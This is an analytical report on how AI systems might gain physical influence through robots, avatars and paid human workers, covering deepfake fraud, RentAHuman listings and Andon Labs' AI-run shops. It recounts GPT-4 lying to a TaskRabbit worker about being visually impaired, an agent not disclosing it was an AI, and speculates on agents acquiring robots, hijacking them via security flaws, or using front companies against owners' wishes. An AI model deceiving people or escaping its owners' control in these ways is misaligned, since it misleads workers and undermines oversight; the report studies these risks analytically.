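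That is the strongest evidence against Brooks, because the hands had not changed. But the company first trained its model further on each task, and Brooks had already said that a robot hand can look impressive at one task and be unable to do the next. Holson has since set a harder list. π0.7's success at tasks it had not practised answers Brooks more directly, if other laboratories can reproduce it.

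A reader of Brooks's essay raised a different objection, that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her movements are very different from other people's and that she works in an office. Most people can reach into a bag and pull out the right object without looking. Someone who can't feel the object has to look, and many factory and nursing jobs involve reaching into places nobody can see.

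Overall, the results support Cotra's view for the jobs that robots have attempted so far. Software has improved a great deal in two years while grippers have barely changed, so grippers can't have been what held those tasks back. But researchers tend to choose tasks that their grippers can manage, which makes hands look like less of an obstacle than they are. Brooks's argument remains strong for work that needs both force and a sense of touch, such as freeing a rusted bolt behind a pipe. Much repair work is like that, and an AI that maintained its own power station would have to do it.

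The two explanations also overlap. According to Coefficient Giving's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, the largest models for handling objects train on about 1% of the computing power used by the most advanced AI models in other fields. Coefficient Giving says the robotics models seem to be limited by a lack of data. Some of the missing data is video of ordinary jobs, which companies can collect quickly. If the rest is touch data, someone will have to build better robot hands to collect it, so hardware will partly limit the AI models too.

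### Machines built for one job

An AI that needed physical work done wouldn't have to wait for this dispute to end. Lee points out that for most tasks there is already a simpler robot that is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a humanoid, and that can do about 90% of the work if a person brings it the parts.

Warehouse and factory robots can do without humanlike hands because people adapt the work to them. Warehouses use suction cups to pick up parcels, and Brooks notes that packaging has changed to suit them, with soft mailing bags that are easy to grip. A factory robot that tightens screws doesn't hold a screwdriver, because engineers bolt the driver to the end of its arm. Brooks expects humanoids to develop in the same direction. He thinks that within fifteen years, the machines people call humanoids will have wheels, one to three arms, and often grippers or suction cups instead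 of fingers.

Existing machines also far outnumber humanoids. Amazon alone has more than a million warehouse robots, over 60 times the number of humanoids the whole industry made in 2025. Cranes, lorries, drones and laboratory instruments can move things on command. An AI with access to a port's control system could move more cargo in an hour than a thousand humanoids could.

Purpose-built machines can't do the work that falls between their separate tasks. A self-driving lorry can't unload itself, and a welding robot can't walk over to a jammed conveyor and free it. People do this work today. Humanoids would matter most to an AI that was trying to do without people, since a single design could do many of these jobs. For almost any lesser aim, purpose-built machines with a few human helpers would be more useful than humanoids and much easier to get.

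### How an AI could come to control robots

The most likely way for an AI to gain a physical presence is for a robot's owner to put it in charge of the robot, and this is becoming easier. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers run its models on their own robots. The models run on remote servers and send movement commands over the network, so customers don't have to build the software themselves. A customer who already used an AI agent to manage orders could let the agent instruct the robot too. The owner might do this just to avoid copying instructions from one screen to another, without ever making a deliberate decision to give the agent a body.

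An agent with money could also have a person or company buy or rent a robot for it. They would have to sign the contract, provide a delivery address, unpack the robot, charge it and connect it to the network. They might believe they were working for an ordinary business. The buyer would be the legal owner and could unplug the robot, so the agent would keep control only as long as the buyer cooperated.

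An AI could also take over robots by exploiting security flaws, as human attackers can. Coefficient Giving lists the seriousness of this risk as an open research question.

### Results that would show general competence

A convincing test would take place in homes and workshops that the robot's makers had never seen. An independent group would choose the places and tasks without revealing them in advance. The robot would get no extra training on those tasks, and its first attempt would count. The group would publish every attempt, including failures, with how long it took and when a person stepped in.

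Researchers should also give the same tasks to a person operating the same robot remotely. Butter-Bench used this comparison, and it would help settle the dispute between Brooks and Cotra. If people complete 95% of the tasks with an ordinary gripper and the model completes 40%, better software could close most of the gap. If people also fail because they can't feel what the gripper is holding, the hand is limiting performance.

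The test would also have to be much longer than those so far. A robot that succeeds in five out of five attempts could still have a true success rate as low as 55%, because a robot with that rate would succeed five times in a row about one time in twenty. To be similarly confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 successes in a row, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes per attempt.

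A harder test would be to leave the robots alone for a month in a building where things wear out. They would have to notice a failing motor, fetch a spare and install it, on another robot if necessary. Success would be strong evidence for Cotra's forecast, particularly if the robots could also repair machines that nobody had told them about. If they folded laundry perfectly for three weeks and then stopped because of a worn elbow joint, the result would favor Lee's view.

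## What avatars on screens, in headsets and as projections can do

Unlike a robot, an avatar has no joints to wear out, and a company can show the same one on a thousand screens at once. But the avatar can affect the physical world only through the people who see and hear it.

### From a spoken question to a moving face

A live avatar is mostly a voice assistant with extra stages at the end. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. Animation software then calculates how the face should move to match the sound, and a renderer draws the face.

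In *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences*, Wampfler, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe an installation where visitors sit and talk to a digital Albert Einstein. A language model writes each reply, then a smaller model picks one of seven emotions for it, which sets the tone of voice and facial expression. The speech audio drives the movements of the face, while the body plays movements recorded from a real person. A camera lets the program comment on a visitor's appearance, such as their blue shorts. Producing a reply takes about 4.7 seconds, and an animation of Einstein thinking fills the wait.

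People in conversation usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns. They manage this by preparing a reply while the other person is still talking, whereas most voice software waits until the speaker has finished. Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues (2026), in *AVTR-1*, give a typical breakdown of the delay for an avatar that they developed:

| Stage | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
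| Recording the user's voice and sending it to the avatar's server | 114 |
| Recognising the words and deciding that the user has finished | 300 |
| Waiting for the language model to start its reply | 650 |
| Collecting enough words to speak | 20 |
| Starting the speech synthesis | 120 |
| Animating and drawing the face | 454 |
| Sending sound and pictures back and playing them | 89 |
| Passing data between the avatar's server and the voice service | 10 |
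| Total | 1,757 |

The total delay is almost nine times the usual gap between speakers in human conversation. Kravtsov and colleagues measured only the delay added by the face, which averaged 454 milliseconds over ten exchanges, and took most of the other figures from a published estimate for voice systems. Without a face, the same assistant would answer in about 1.3 seconds.

A faster language model would reduce the delay most, but animating the face also takes a minimum amount of time. AVTR-1 generates movement in batches of a fifth of a second, and it needs the speech for the next batch before it can draw the current one. Including drawing time, the delay is at least 305 milliseconds, so this avatar would answer more slowly than a person even if the language model replied instantly.

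The speed of drawing avatars is no longer much of an obstacle. AVTR-1 shows 25 frames a second, while *EmbodiedHead* (2026) reports 59 on a single graphics processor and *StreamingTalker* (2025) reports up to 40 in a live demonstration.

A convincing avatar also has to look as though it is listening. Kravtsov and colleagues found that the usual measures of listening movement are poor at detecting whether an avatar is actually listening. Some programs that never received the other person's speech scored better on these measures than programs that did, apparently because plausible nodding is enough to score well.

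They therefore tried to predict a listener's next movement with and without the speaker's words, using the listener's own past and the speaker's movements both times. If *E₁* is the error without the words and *E₂* the error with them, the gain is ln(*E₁*/*E₂*). They subtracted the average gain that remained when they shifted the speaker's part in time, since that much could come from chance. Human listeners scored 0.72 ten-thousandths and AVTR-1 scored 0.57 ten-thousandths. The scores of programs that didn't receive the speaker's words were indistinguishable from zero. Even the human score is tiny, and a high score doesn't mean good listening, but the test shows that a user can't safely infer from a nod that the program has heard anything.

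### What each display needs

The same animated character can appear on several kinds of display, which differ in who can see it and what somebody has to install.

| Display | Who sees the avatar | What it needs in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Flat screen | Anyone facing it | A screen, loudspeaker and microphone |
| Augmented-reality glasses, which add pictures to the wearer's view | Only the wearer | Glasses for each viewer, with sensors that track the head if the figure is to stay in one place |
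| Headset, which covers the eyes | Only the wearer | A headset for each viewer and clear floor to move in |
| Projection | Anyone standing in the right area | A projector, a surface such as clear film or glass, and fairly dim light |

Advertisers often call projections holograms. A true hologram reproduces the light that would come from a solid object, so a viewer can see its sides by moving around it. Most of the "holograms" in shops and on stages are flat pictures on a transparent surface.

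An avatar for a flat screen is easy to get. The AI company xAI added animated characters to its Grok app in July 2025. In the video game Whispers from the Star, the player holds down a button while talking to a character, so the software doesn't have to guess when the player has finished. *EchoAvatar* (2026) infers that the game uses much the same stages as the Einstein installation. Kravtsov and colleagues have released AVTR-1 for others to run, and it works in real time on consumer graphics processors.

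The other displays are on sale too, though few people buy them to meet a character. Apple launched its Vision Pro headset in February 2024 at $3,499. Meta's first glasses with a built-in display went on sale in September 2025 at $799, but that display is small, sits in one lens and is better suited to messages and maps than to a figure standing in the room. The Japanese company Gatebox has sold a small projected character in a glass cylinder. The Einstein installation is a proof of concept with its own furnished set. Glasses light enough to wear all day that show a life-size, fluent companion fixed in place in the owner's home are still mainly limited to demonstrations.

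### The forecast that assistants would get bodies

In the film *Her* (2013), a man falls in love with Samantha, a computer assistant who has only a voice. She finds a woman willing to stand in as her body. In a 2014 review, the inventor Ray Kurzweil called Samantha's lack of a body unrealistic. He thought lens-mounted displays could easily show the man a body for her, and he expected an AI like her to arrive in about 2029.

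Kurzweil was right that drawing the body would be the easy part, since a single graphics processor can now do it. The glasses have developed more slowly. The forecast runs to 2029, three years from now, so it is too early to call it wrong.

The film's critic seems to have overestimated how much people would miss the body, and so far the film has been a better guide to what they will accept. The users who protested over GPT-4o had become attached to it through text and voice alone.

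### A robot in the room, on video or made of pixels

Researchers have compared physical robots with on-screen characters for decades. Many measure social presence, a person's sense of being with someone, by questionnaire or by behaviour. Jamy Li's *The benefit of being physically present* (2015) reviewed 33 experimental works that compared robots in the same room, the same robots on video, and virtual characters.

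Li's review found that people viewed robots more positively and found them more persuasive when the robots were physically present. When both were on a screen, people responded no differently to a real robot than to a virtual character. Li concluded that physical presence makes the difference and that a mechanical body has no effect by itself. The review counted the results in each direction but did not calculate an average effect, so it doesn't show how large the benefit of physical presence is.

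In one such experiment, people moved books while working with a humanoid robot that was either beside them or on live video. Bainbridge and colleagues, in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, found that participants readily greeted and cooperated with the robot in both cases. They were more likely to carry out an unusual request when the robot was physically present, and they also kept further away from it. A screen might be nearly as good as a robot for an AI that wants ordinary help, but less effective when a request is odd enough to make someone hesitate.

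Recent studies are harder to interpret because they often change other things along with the body. In *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI* (2026), people connected wires with an AI's help, either using real parts or dragging pictures on a screen. Social presence averaged 4.09 in the physical task and 5.55 online, and trust averaged 4.87 and 5.74. This appears to be the opposite of Li's result, but the physical task itself may have lowered the scores, because the connectors were fiddly and people worried about electric shocks.

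The study also reports an oddly small effect size for social presence, 0.06. Effect size normally means the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores, so a difference of 1.46 would require a spread of about 24 points. That makes no sense when the averages are 4 and 5.5. Either the figure is wrong or it refers to some other comparison.

In interviews for *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), people who worked beside a real robot based their trust on being with it and watching it, while those in the virtual version judged it by its results. If this holds more widely, an avatar would have to perform well to gain some of the trust that a robot gains by being physically present. Trust in the real robot still had limits, and people played down how much it did by itself.

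Physical presence also seems to help when a person is speaking from a distance. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) describes field trials of a human-looking robot that lets someone talk to people from elsewhere. Many participants rated it favourably against video calls and reported a strong sense of being together. This is only suggestive, because visitors who try an android at an event may enjoy the novelty. *Botson* (2026) cites an experiment in which people preferred playing rock-paper-scissors with the robot Pepper to playing with an AI that had no body, partly because they were less likely to suspect the robot of cheating.

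An avatar can also change how people feel about a physical robot in the same room. In *Enhancing Patient Acceptance of Robotic Ultrasound through Conversational Virtual Agent* (2025), a robot moved an ultrasound probe over the bodies of people wearing headsets, while a virtual assistant talked to them and appeared to hold the probe. Trust was higher in every version with the assistant than with the robot alone, and several participants said the animated hand was crucial. Trust was highest when people could see both the assistant and the real robot, and some said they wanted to watch the robot in case it went wrong. The assistant could also answer questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its appearance from that of the conversation.

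It is unclear how Li's conclusion applies to augmented reality glasses. A character seen through them appears to stand in the room, as a robot does, but the wearer knows that it can't touch anything. The glasses could give an avatar most of a robot's advantage if people respond to where something seems to be, but they will add little if people respond to what it could do to them.

A face can also put people off, particularly if it looks almost human, an effect known as the uncanny valley. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviews research on whether this eeriness reduces trust. Most of the studies used still images or videos, while only seven used physical robots and four used virtual characters that appeared live. Someone's dislike of a face in a photograph is weak evidence of how they would treat it after a useful conversation.

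### The video meeting at Arup

Fraud is better evidence than questionnaires that an image can make people act, because the victims spend real money. In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, asking for help with a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but he joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The South China Morning Post reports that he then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. The transfers totalled HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million.

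The people on the call were prerecorded deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. According to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong Government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, police believed the fraudsters had made the video from clips and recordings available online. The employee told police that the fake officer spent most of the call giving instructions, The Standard reports. This helped the fraud because people don't usually find it strange when a senior manager does all the talking. The fake officer then ended the meeting on a pretext, and the fraudsters sent the rest of their orders by instant message.

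The police recommend asking a suspicious caller to turn their head, testing them with questions, and phoning back before sending money. A recording fails all three checks. A live avatar could answer the questions, because a language model would be writing its replies. AVTR-1 might still fail the head-turning check, because it moves the head according to the sound of the conversation and seems unable to turn it when asked. Phoning the real person on a known number works against both kinds of fake.

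The Arup case shows that an image on a screen can persuade someone to transfer a large sum. But people chose the victim, wrote the story and collected the proceeds, so the case doesn't show that an AI system could run such a fraud.

Later cases are larger, though they only partly involve video. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three men accused of stealing more than $129 million by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. They allegedly approached thousands of companies and used AI to imitate an executive's voice and "sometimes the image", according to The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026). One of the men allegedly played the lawyers himself, using a handwritten script. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) puts the largest listed loss at $11.6 million.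 The charges are unproven, and no published figure shows how much of the money was taken after a video call.

Help Net Security also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 36% of companies' security chiefs reported at least one deepfake incident on an employee video call in the past year, and 41% reported one on an audio call. Attempts are therefore common, but the survey figures don't measure how often they succeed. National fraud totals are even less useful for judging this. IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* reports that UK losses from scams in which victims authorised the payment themselves rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, but that total includes fake online shops and romance scams, with or without AI.

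The most useful comparison with Arup is a fraud at Fideuram, an Italian private bank, that involved no reported video. In February 2026 the bank's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the head of its parent company, then a phone call in a cloned voice that imitated a senior lawyer. Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* reports that he had his staff send €95 million abroad, of which the authorities have recovered about €53 million. The amount sent was about four times what Arup lost. Fideuram shows that a fraudster can succeed without showing a face, but two cases can't establish whether a face helps, especially since a bank chairman can move more money than an employee can.

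### Interface or influence

An engineer could reasonably describe an avatar as just an interface, no more a physical presence than a telephone is. Kravtsov and colleagues call their system a "visual add-on". It receives speech that another program has already produced, so the face has no part in deciding what to say. Switching the face off would leave the AI with the same knowledge, plans and access to accounts and machines.

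The opposite view starts from the fact that social robots deal with people mainly by non-physical means, as *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) points out. For example, a robot that reminds someone to take a pill succeeds when the person picks up the pill. It can use gaze, gestures and its distance from the person to get attention and seem trustworthy. An avatar can also use gaze and gestures, and in augmented-reality glasses it can perhaps use something like distance. On this view, if the robot gets credit when the person picks up the pill, an avatar on a tablet screen that achieves the same result should too.

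The second view is right about the effects. HK$200 million left Arup's accounts, and the video influenced that outcome even though an employee made the transfers. But the argument may be broader than its supporters want, because a letter can also get someone to take a pill. Apart from any attachment a user may form, the case for treating an avatar as a separate route to physical influence depends on how much the face adds to the same words in text or speech. Neither the robot experiments nor the fraud cases measure that.

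An experiment could test whether the form in which a language model appears changes how people respond to its requests. Researchers would randomly assign people to deal with the same model through text, a voice, a talking face on a screen, or a figure that, seen through augmented-reality glasses, appears to stand in the room. The model would make the same requests in each case, some ordinary and some odd, such as carrying a box to another floor or sending a stranger money that the researchers had provided. The researchers would give more weight to what people did than to their answers on a questionnaire.

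An experiment comparing an avatar with a voice alone would need to control for delay. A face adds almost half a second to each reply, so if people found the avatar less persuasive, the wait might be the cause. Researchers could delay the voice's replies by the same amount in one part of the experiment and let each version run at its natural speed in another. They would also need to test familiar and unfamiliar faces separately, because the Arup employee obeyed someone he thought he knew.

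The experiment would need more people than most laboratories recruit. Suppose half of those who hear only a voice do as it asks. Researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% among those who also see a face, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 55% would take about 1,560 per group. If an experiment of that size found no difference between the face and the voice, companies worried about fraud would do better to check their phone calls than to look for flaws in video, and an AI that needed someone to run an errand would have little reason to appear on a screen.

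## Whether people carry out tasks for AI agents for pay

An AI agent can offer people money to carry out tasks even if it can't win them over with a face or a voice. Workers don't have to like or trust a customer to do a paid job, and many people already take jobs through apps from customers they never meet.

### The worker who solved a CAPTCHA for GPT-4

The best-known early test took place before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, was checking whether the model could gain resources and copy itself. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked, apparently joking, whether the customer was a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it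 should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

The testers pointed GPT-4 towards TaskRabbit, and a researcher did the browsing because the model had no working tool for using web pages. GPT-4 itself wrote the messages, including the lie. The test shows that a worker would do a small job for a customer that was really a program, but it provides little evidence about whether the program could have hired anyone alone. The Center concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at gaining resources without help.

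### How an agent hires through RentAHuman

Three years later, RentAHuman let agents hire people without a person operating the site for them. Software can use the site through its programming interface, which accepts commands from any program, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, an agent can search for people by skill, place and hourly rate, and then book one. It can also post a "bounty", a public listing that states the job, the price and the number of people wanted, and wait for applications.

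The site keeps the payment in escrow until the customer approves the proof. According to PkgStats, which reproduces the notes for the site's agent software, customers with ordinary accounts who hire a particular person pay the deposit through the payment company Stripe. Customers with business accounts pay after confirming that the work is finished. If the customer opens a dispute, the money stays frozen until the site's staff review the case.

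Somebody still has to give the agent an account and a way to fund it.

### What the listings ask for

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February 2026. The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third offered under $10. Most allowed people to work from anywhere. Only 14 required someone to be at a particular place, although the site is for hiring people to act in the physical world.

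Some listings were plainly improper. Both researchers read every listing separately, compared their judgments and sorted the abuse into six classes:

- opening accounts in bulk for someone else;
- posing as another person, for example in job interviews;
- collecting information about places and people;
- faking popularity on social media;
- helping to get past login codes;
- signing up for financial services to earn referral bonuses.

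The researchers then wrote seven simple screening rules, which look for signs such as requests to open accounts or to move the conversation to another messaging service. The rules flagged 52 listings, only one of which the researchers considered harmless. That result is probably too favourable, because they wrote the rules after reading the same listings and didn't test them on new ones. The totals also don't match, since the six classes contain 35 cases but the rules supposedly caught 51, and the paper doesn't explain what was wrong with the others. The result is still good evidence that the site did very little screening in its first weeks, because even a crude filter would have caught requests for a hundred new email accounts.

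By the end of May, physical work was more common. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected 981 listings from RentAHuman and a smaller rival. Removing advertisements and offers of services left 779 task listings. Of these, 48.5% called for action in the physical world, 37.1% for a photograph as proof and 30.9% for proof of the worker's identity. About one in five called for work or evidence on several occasions.

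A customer who directs people from a distance can't check the work in person and has to ask for evidence, which often reveals more about the worker than the job itself would. A person who photographs a shop for $10 may also have to reveal their name, location and social media account. YeckehZaare studied only what the listings requested, so his figures don't show how many workers agreed to provide it.

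### Who is behind a listing

Of the 303 listings in February, 99 came through programmatic channels (52 through the programming interface and 47 through MCP). Some of these may be jobs from people rather than AI agents, because a person can write a short script that posts listings through the interface, or tell a chatbot connected through MCP exactly what to post and approve the text before it goes out. The count can also miss jobs from AI agents, because an agent that operates an ordinary web browser looks like a human visitor.

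Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for further signs of automation. One MCP account posted 20 listings under three names, including "Claude", with a typical gap of 28 seconds between them. Another system posted seven listings that paid people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. It told workers to send their answers to an address that only a program running on the poster's own computer could use. These are convincing signs that software posted the listings, but they don't show who decided to have people call the library.

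Two other listings came through MCP and read more like an agent's own requests. An account called "Clawdia" requested someone to meet a person outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. An account called "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for a robot shell design, including screw positions and camera holes. The description included "I need a body", and 31 people applied.

If nobody suggested the robot shell to the agent, the listing would be a documented case of an AI system trying to obtain a body for itself. Mehta and Deshkumar think the detailed specifications and rapid posting fit a listing that an agent wrote without help. But a language model will produce detailed specifications for anyone who asks, and the account's owner may have wanted a robot companion or meant the listing as a joke. Only the owner's instructions to the agent could show whether the idea came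 from the owner, and those aren't public.

The site's own labels don't help much in telling whether a person or an AI agent posted a task. In February the site labelled 300 of the 303 listings "human", including all 99 from the programmatic channels. *Hire a human*, an El País article by Pérez Colomé (2026), gives YeckehZaare's later count of the 779 tasks by poster: 676 were labelled human, 72 agent or bot, and 31 "other". The labels come from the users or the site, and outsiders can't check them.

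The 72 listings also came from only 20 displayed names, and one name accounted for half the listings, so it is risky to generalize about what agents request. Physical action appeared in 75.0% of the listings labeled agent or bot and 44.7% of those labeled human, as one would expect if agents hire people mainly for things they can't do themselves. But 30 of the 72 were for research fieldwork, so a few projects could have produced most of the difference. YeckehZaare chose his main comparison after seeing the data and treats the pattern as a hypothesis.

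RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents". This is fairly strong evidence that people still make most of the decisions to hire, because Liteplo has good reason to stress the role of AI, which made the site famous.

### Many profiles and few finished jobs

Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that 130 people applied to work through RentAHuman overnight after its launch, 1,000 the next day and another 145,000 a day later. By December 2026 the site was advertising more than 787,000 profiles, but its home page gave no figure for completed jobs.

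| Date in 2026 | People registered | Work on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | About 539,000 | 303 listings with places for 12,049 workers; 295 places filled |
| March | Nearly 600,000 | No count |
| 31 May | No count | 779 task listings, of which customers had already cancelled 404 |
| December | More than 787,000 | No count |

Creating a profile doesn't commit anyone to doing a task. Many of those who signed up may have been curious or wanted a story to tell, and may not have been willing to cross town for $10. The number of profiles therefore measures interest in the idea rather than willingness to do the work.

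There are far fewer records of work. In February, the site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of them showed no places filled by a worker. A customer can evidently close a listing as completed whether or not anyone has done the job. Of the 295 filled places, 194 were in nine listings, mostly campaigns to get followers on social media. The study gives a fill rate of 0.8%, although 295 out of 12,049 places is 2.4%, which is still very low.

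These records could miss some work. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The customer never accepted the application or paid, so the site recorded no job even though the work was done. If this happens often, people are doing more work for such customers than the site records, but the extra work is unpaid.

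Y Combinator, a start-up investor, has published Liteplo's claim that the site reached 500,000 users and $20,000 of monthly recurring revenue in two weeks. That is about four cents per user per month. Recurring revenue normally comes from subscriptions, which people can buy without ever hiring anyone or doing any work.

Some jobs do get done. The Hungarian artist Peter Weiler paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The sign was wrong, because Weiler himself wanted to try the site and offered the money. Someone else earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing never explained why, so the Porto job is evidence that a person will do something odd for a stranger without knowing the purpose.

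RentAHuman's competitors had almost no listings. In May, YeckehZaare found one on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four. If large numbers of agents needed people for errands, some of that demand should have reached these sites. But agents can also hire through ordinary sites such as TaskRabbit, so a lack of listings on specialist sites doesn't prove that they hire nobody.

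### From a vending machine to a shop with staff

The clearest cases of agents directing paid workers come from Andon Labs, the company behind the butter-delivery tests. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which the model Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Among other mistakes, Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let customers talk it into giving discounts. It once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer.

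Andon Labs then installed more machines in the offices of other AI companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven, with more than $14,000 in total sales. An agent could pay the company a fee for physical help, such as restocking. The agents were directing human work, but they didn't have to find or persuade workers, because the company had arranged the labour in advance.

Andon Labs's office agent, Bengt, had to find a worker when the company asked it to get a small gym assembled on the roof. Andon Labs gave it a phone and let it watch through a camera. According to ProgKids, a blog that retells the story, the agent also had access to a bank account, and its first attempts on TaskRabbit brought eight rejections. In *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, Andon Labs reports that a man named Vadim had turned up by the end of the week, and that the agent phoned him with instructions,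 followed his progress on camera, paid him ten times the minimum wage and left a good review.

The agent didn't tell Vadim that it was an AI or that it was watching him, which Andon Labs calls a mistake. When the company phoned him afterwards, he said he had known it was an AI because the caller "sounded like a bot". He found it funny and had no complaints. One cheerful, very well-paid worker can't represent everyone, but the case goes much further than the GPT-4 test because the agent did the hiring itself and the worker did a physical job even though he had guessed that an AI was employing him.

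In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. SFist (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease and told an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to create a shop for under $100,000 and make a profit. Luna chose the goods and the prices and dealt with suppliers. It also posted job ads, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

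The AI agent Luna relied on people more than claims about its autonomy suggest. Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. Moneywise reports that the founders had to sign the lease and that the company's staff still approve significant purchases. One founder said that Luna otherwise had "full autonomy". A post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, similarly says that a failure would be the agent's own and not the work of "engineers pulling levers behind a curtain", but staff do have some of that control because they approve large purchases.

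Luna had no trouble recruiting, but it managed its staff badly. It failed to schedule anyone for the opening day. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also mentions large orders that the shop didn't need.

Headlines about an AI firing a person give the agent, Luna, too much credit for its first dismissal, because people noticed the problem, raised the question and took the action. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but didn't apply it because it had forgotten the policy, and somebody had to tell it to look it up. Bernama's *AI Store Manager Recommends Firing 1st Human Employee In San Francisco* (2026) adds that Andon Labs asked Luna to reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended "parting ways", and the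 company's human staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

### A café with 120 eggs and no stove

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm that spring, run by an agent called Mona on Google's Gemini model. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a strong start. Mona read the lease and listed urgent tasks, including registering the food business and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. Within days it had advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed, rejected some applicants as underqualified and arranged interviews. It hired two baristas and gives them instructions over Slack.

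Mona handled the paperwork better than it handled the kitchen. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week's orders. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches to avoid the problem of fresh ones spoiling. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

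Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that by early May the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. New cafés often lose money in their first weeks, so these figures aren't strong evidence against the agent. The egg order is stronger evidence, because anyone who had stood in that kitchen would have known not to place it.

The shop and the café show that qualified people will apply for, accept and keep a job in which a program gives the daily orders. They don't show whether people would work for a program with no person or company backing it, because the staff in San Francisco know that a real company will pay them even if Luna loses all its money. Most of the details come from Andon Labs, which designs these experiments and benefits from the publicity.

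### People, instructions or papers

To get physical work done, an agent needs a willing person, a way to describe the job and check the result, and the money and legal standing to make a deal. Willing people seem the easiest of these to find. In February, RentAHuman's listings attracted 29,953 or 50,953 applications (the study gives both totals). Even the lower total is more than 100 applications for each place filled.

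However, one reliable person nearby is more useful than a general supply of willing people. Only 404 of YeckehZaare's 779 listings had visible applications, so nearly half may have attracted nobody. Bengt was rejected eight times before it found Vadim, and nobody had collected the San Francisco parcel two days after 30 people had applied to do so. An agent could cope with this if its deadline were flexible, but not if it needed a failed server fan replaced within the hour.

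Describing and checking work causes more trouble, even with good staff. The café's baristas corrected Mona's mistakes because they knew the kitchen and wanted the café to run well. A stranger who gets $25 to deliver 120 eggs has no reason to ask whether the kitchen has a stove. An agent that hires one-off workers therefore loses the corrections that employees make without extra pay.

The agent also has to judge the result from photographs and messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strangers do 80 out of 100 jobs properly and that the evidence reveals half of the failures. The agent gets refunds for those ten and pays for the other 90, so at $25 a job each good one costs about $28, only slightly more than the listed price. But the agent now counts 90 jobs as done when ten of them aren't, and it can't tell which. If a plan depends on five such jobs, the chance that all five are done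 is (80/90)⁵, or about 55%. Better evidence would improve the odds, which helps to explain why so many listings require it.

Money and legal identity are serious obstacles mainly for an agent without its owner's help. In every documented case, a person or company backed the agent. The testers had access to the TaskRabbit site, Andon Labs supplied bank and card access, and its founders signed the lease. A funded account is enough for a small errand, and 13 of the 303 listings in February offered cryptocurrency, which an agent could hold without a bank. Renting a building or employing someone for a year requires a person or company that the law recognises. Who is then responsible for the worker's actions or unpaid wages is a separate legal question.

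For the agents that companies run today, the main difficulty is giving sensible instructions and finding out whether people followed them. An agent acting against its owner's wishes could probably still pay people to run errands, but it would need a human ally or a front company for anything like Andon Market. Better models should make fewer mistakes like the one with the eggs, but landlords still won't accept an agent's signature.

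Another, simpler reason agents have hired so few people is that most agents do what their owners ask, and owners who want a sign held up in Budapest can post the job themselves in five minutes. Hiring by agents makes more sense when an errand comes up in the middle of a long task that nobody is watching, and few people yet give agents such tasks.

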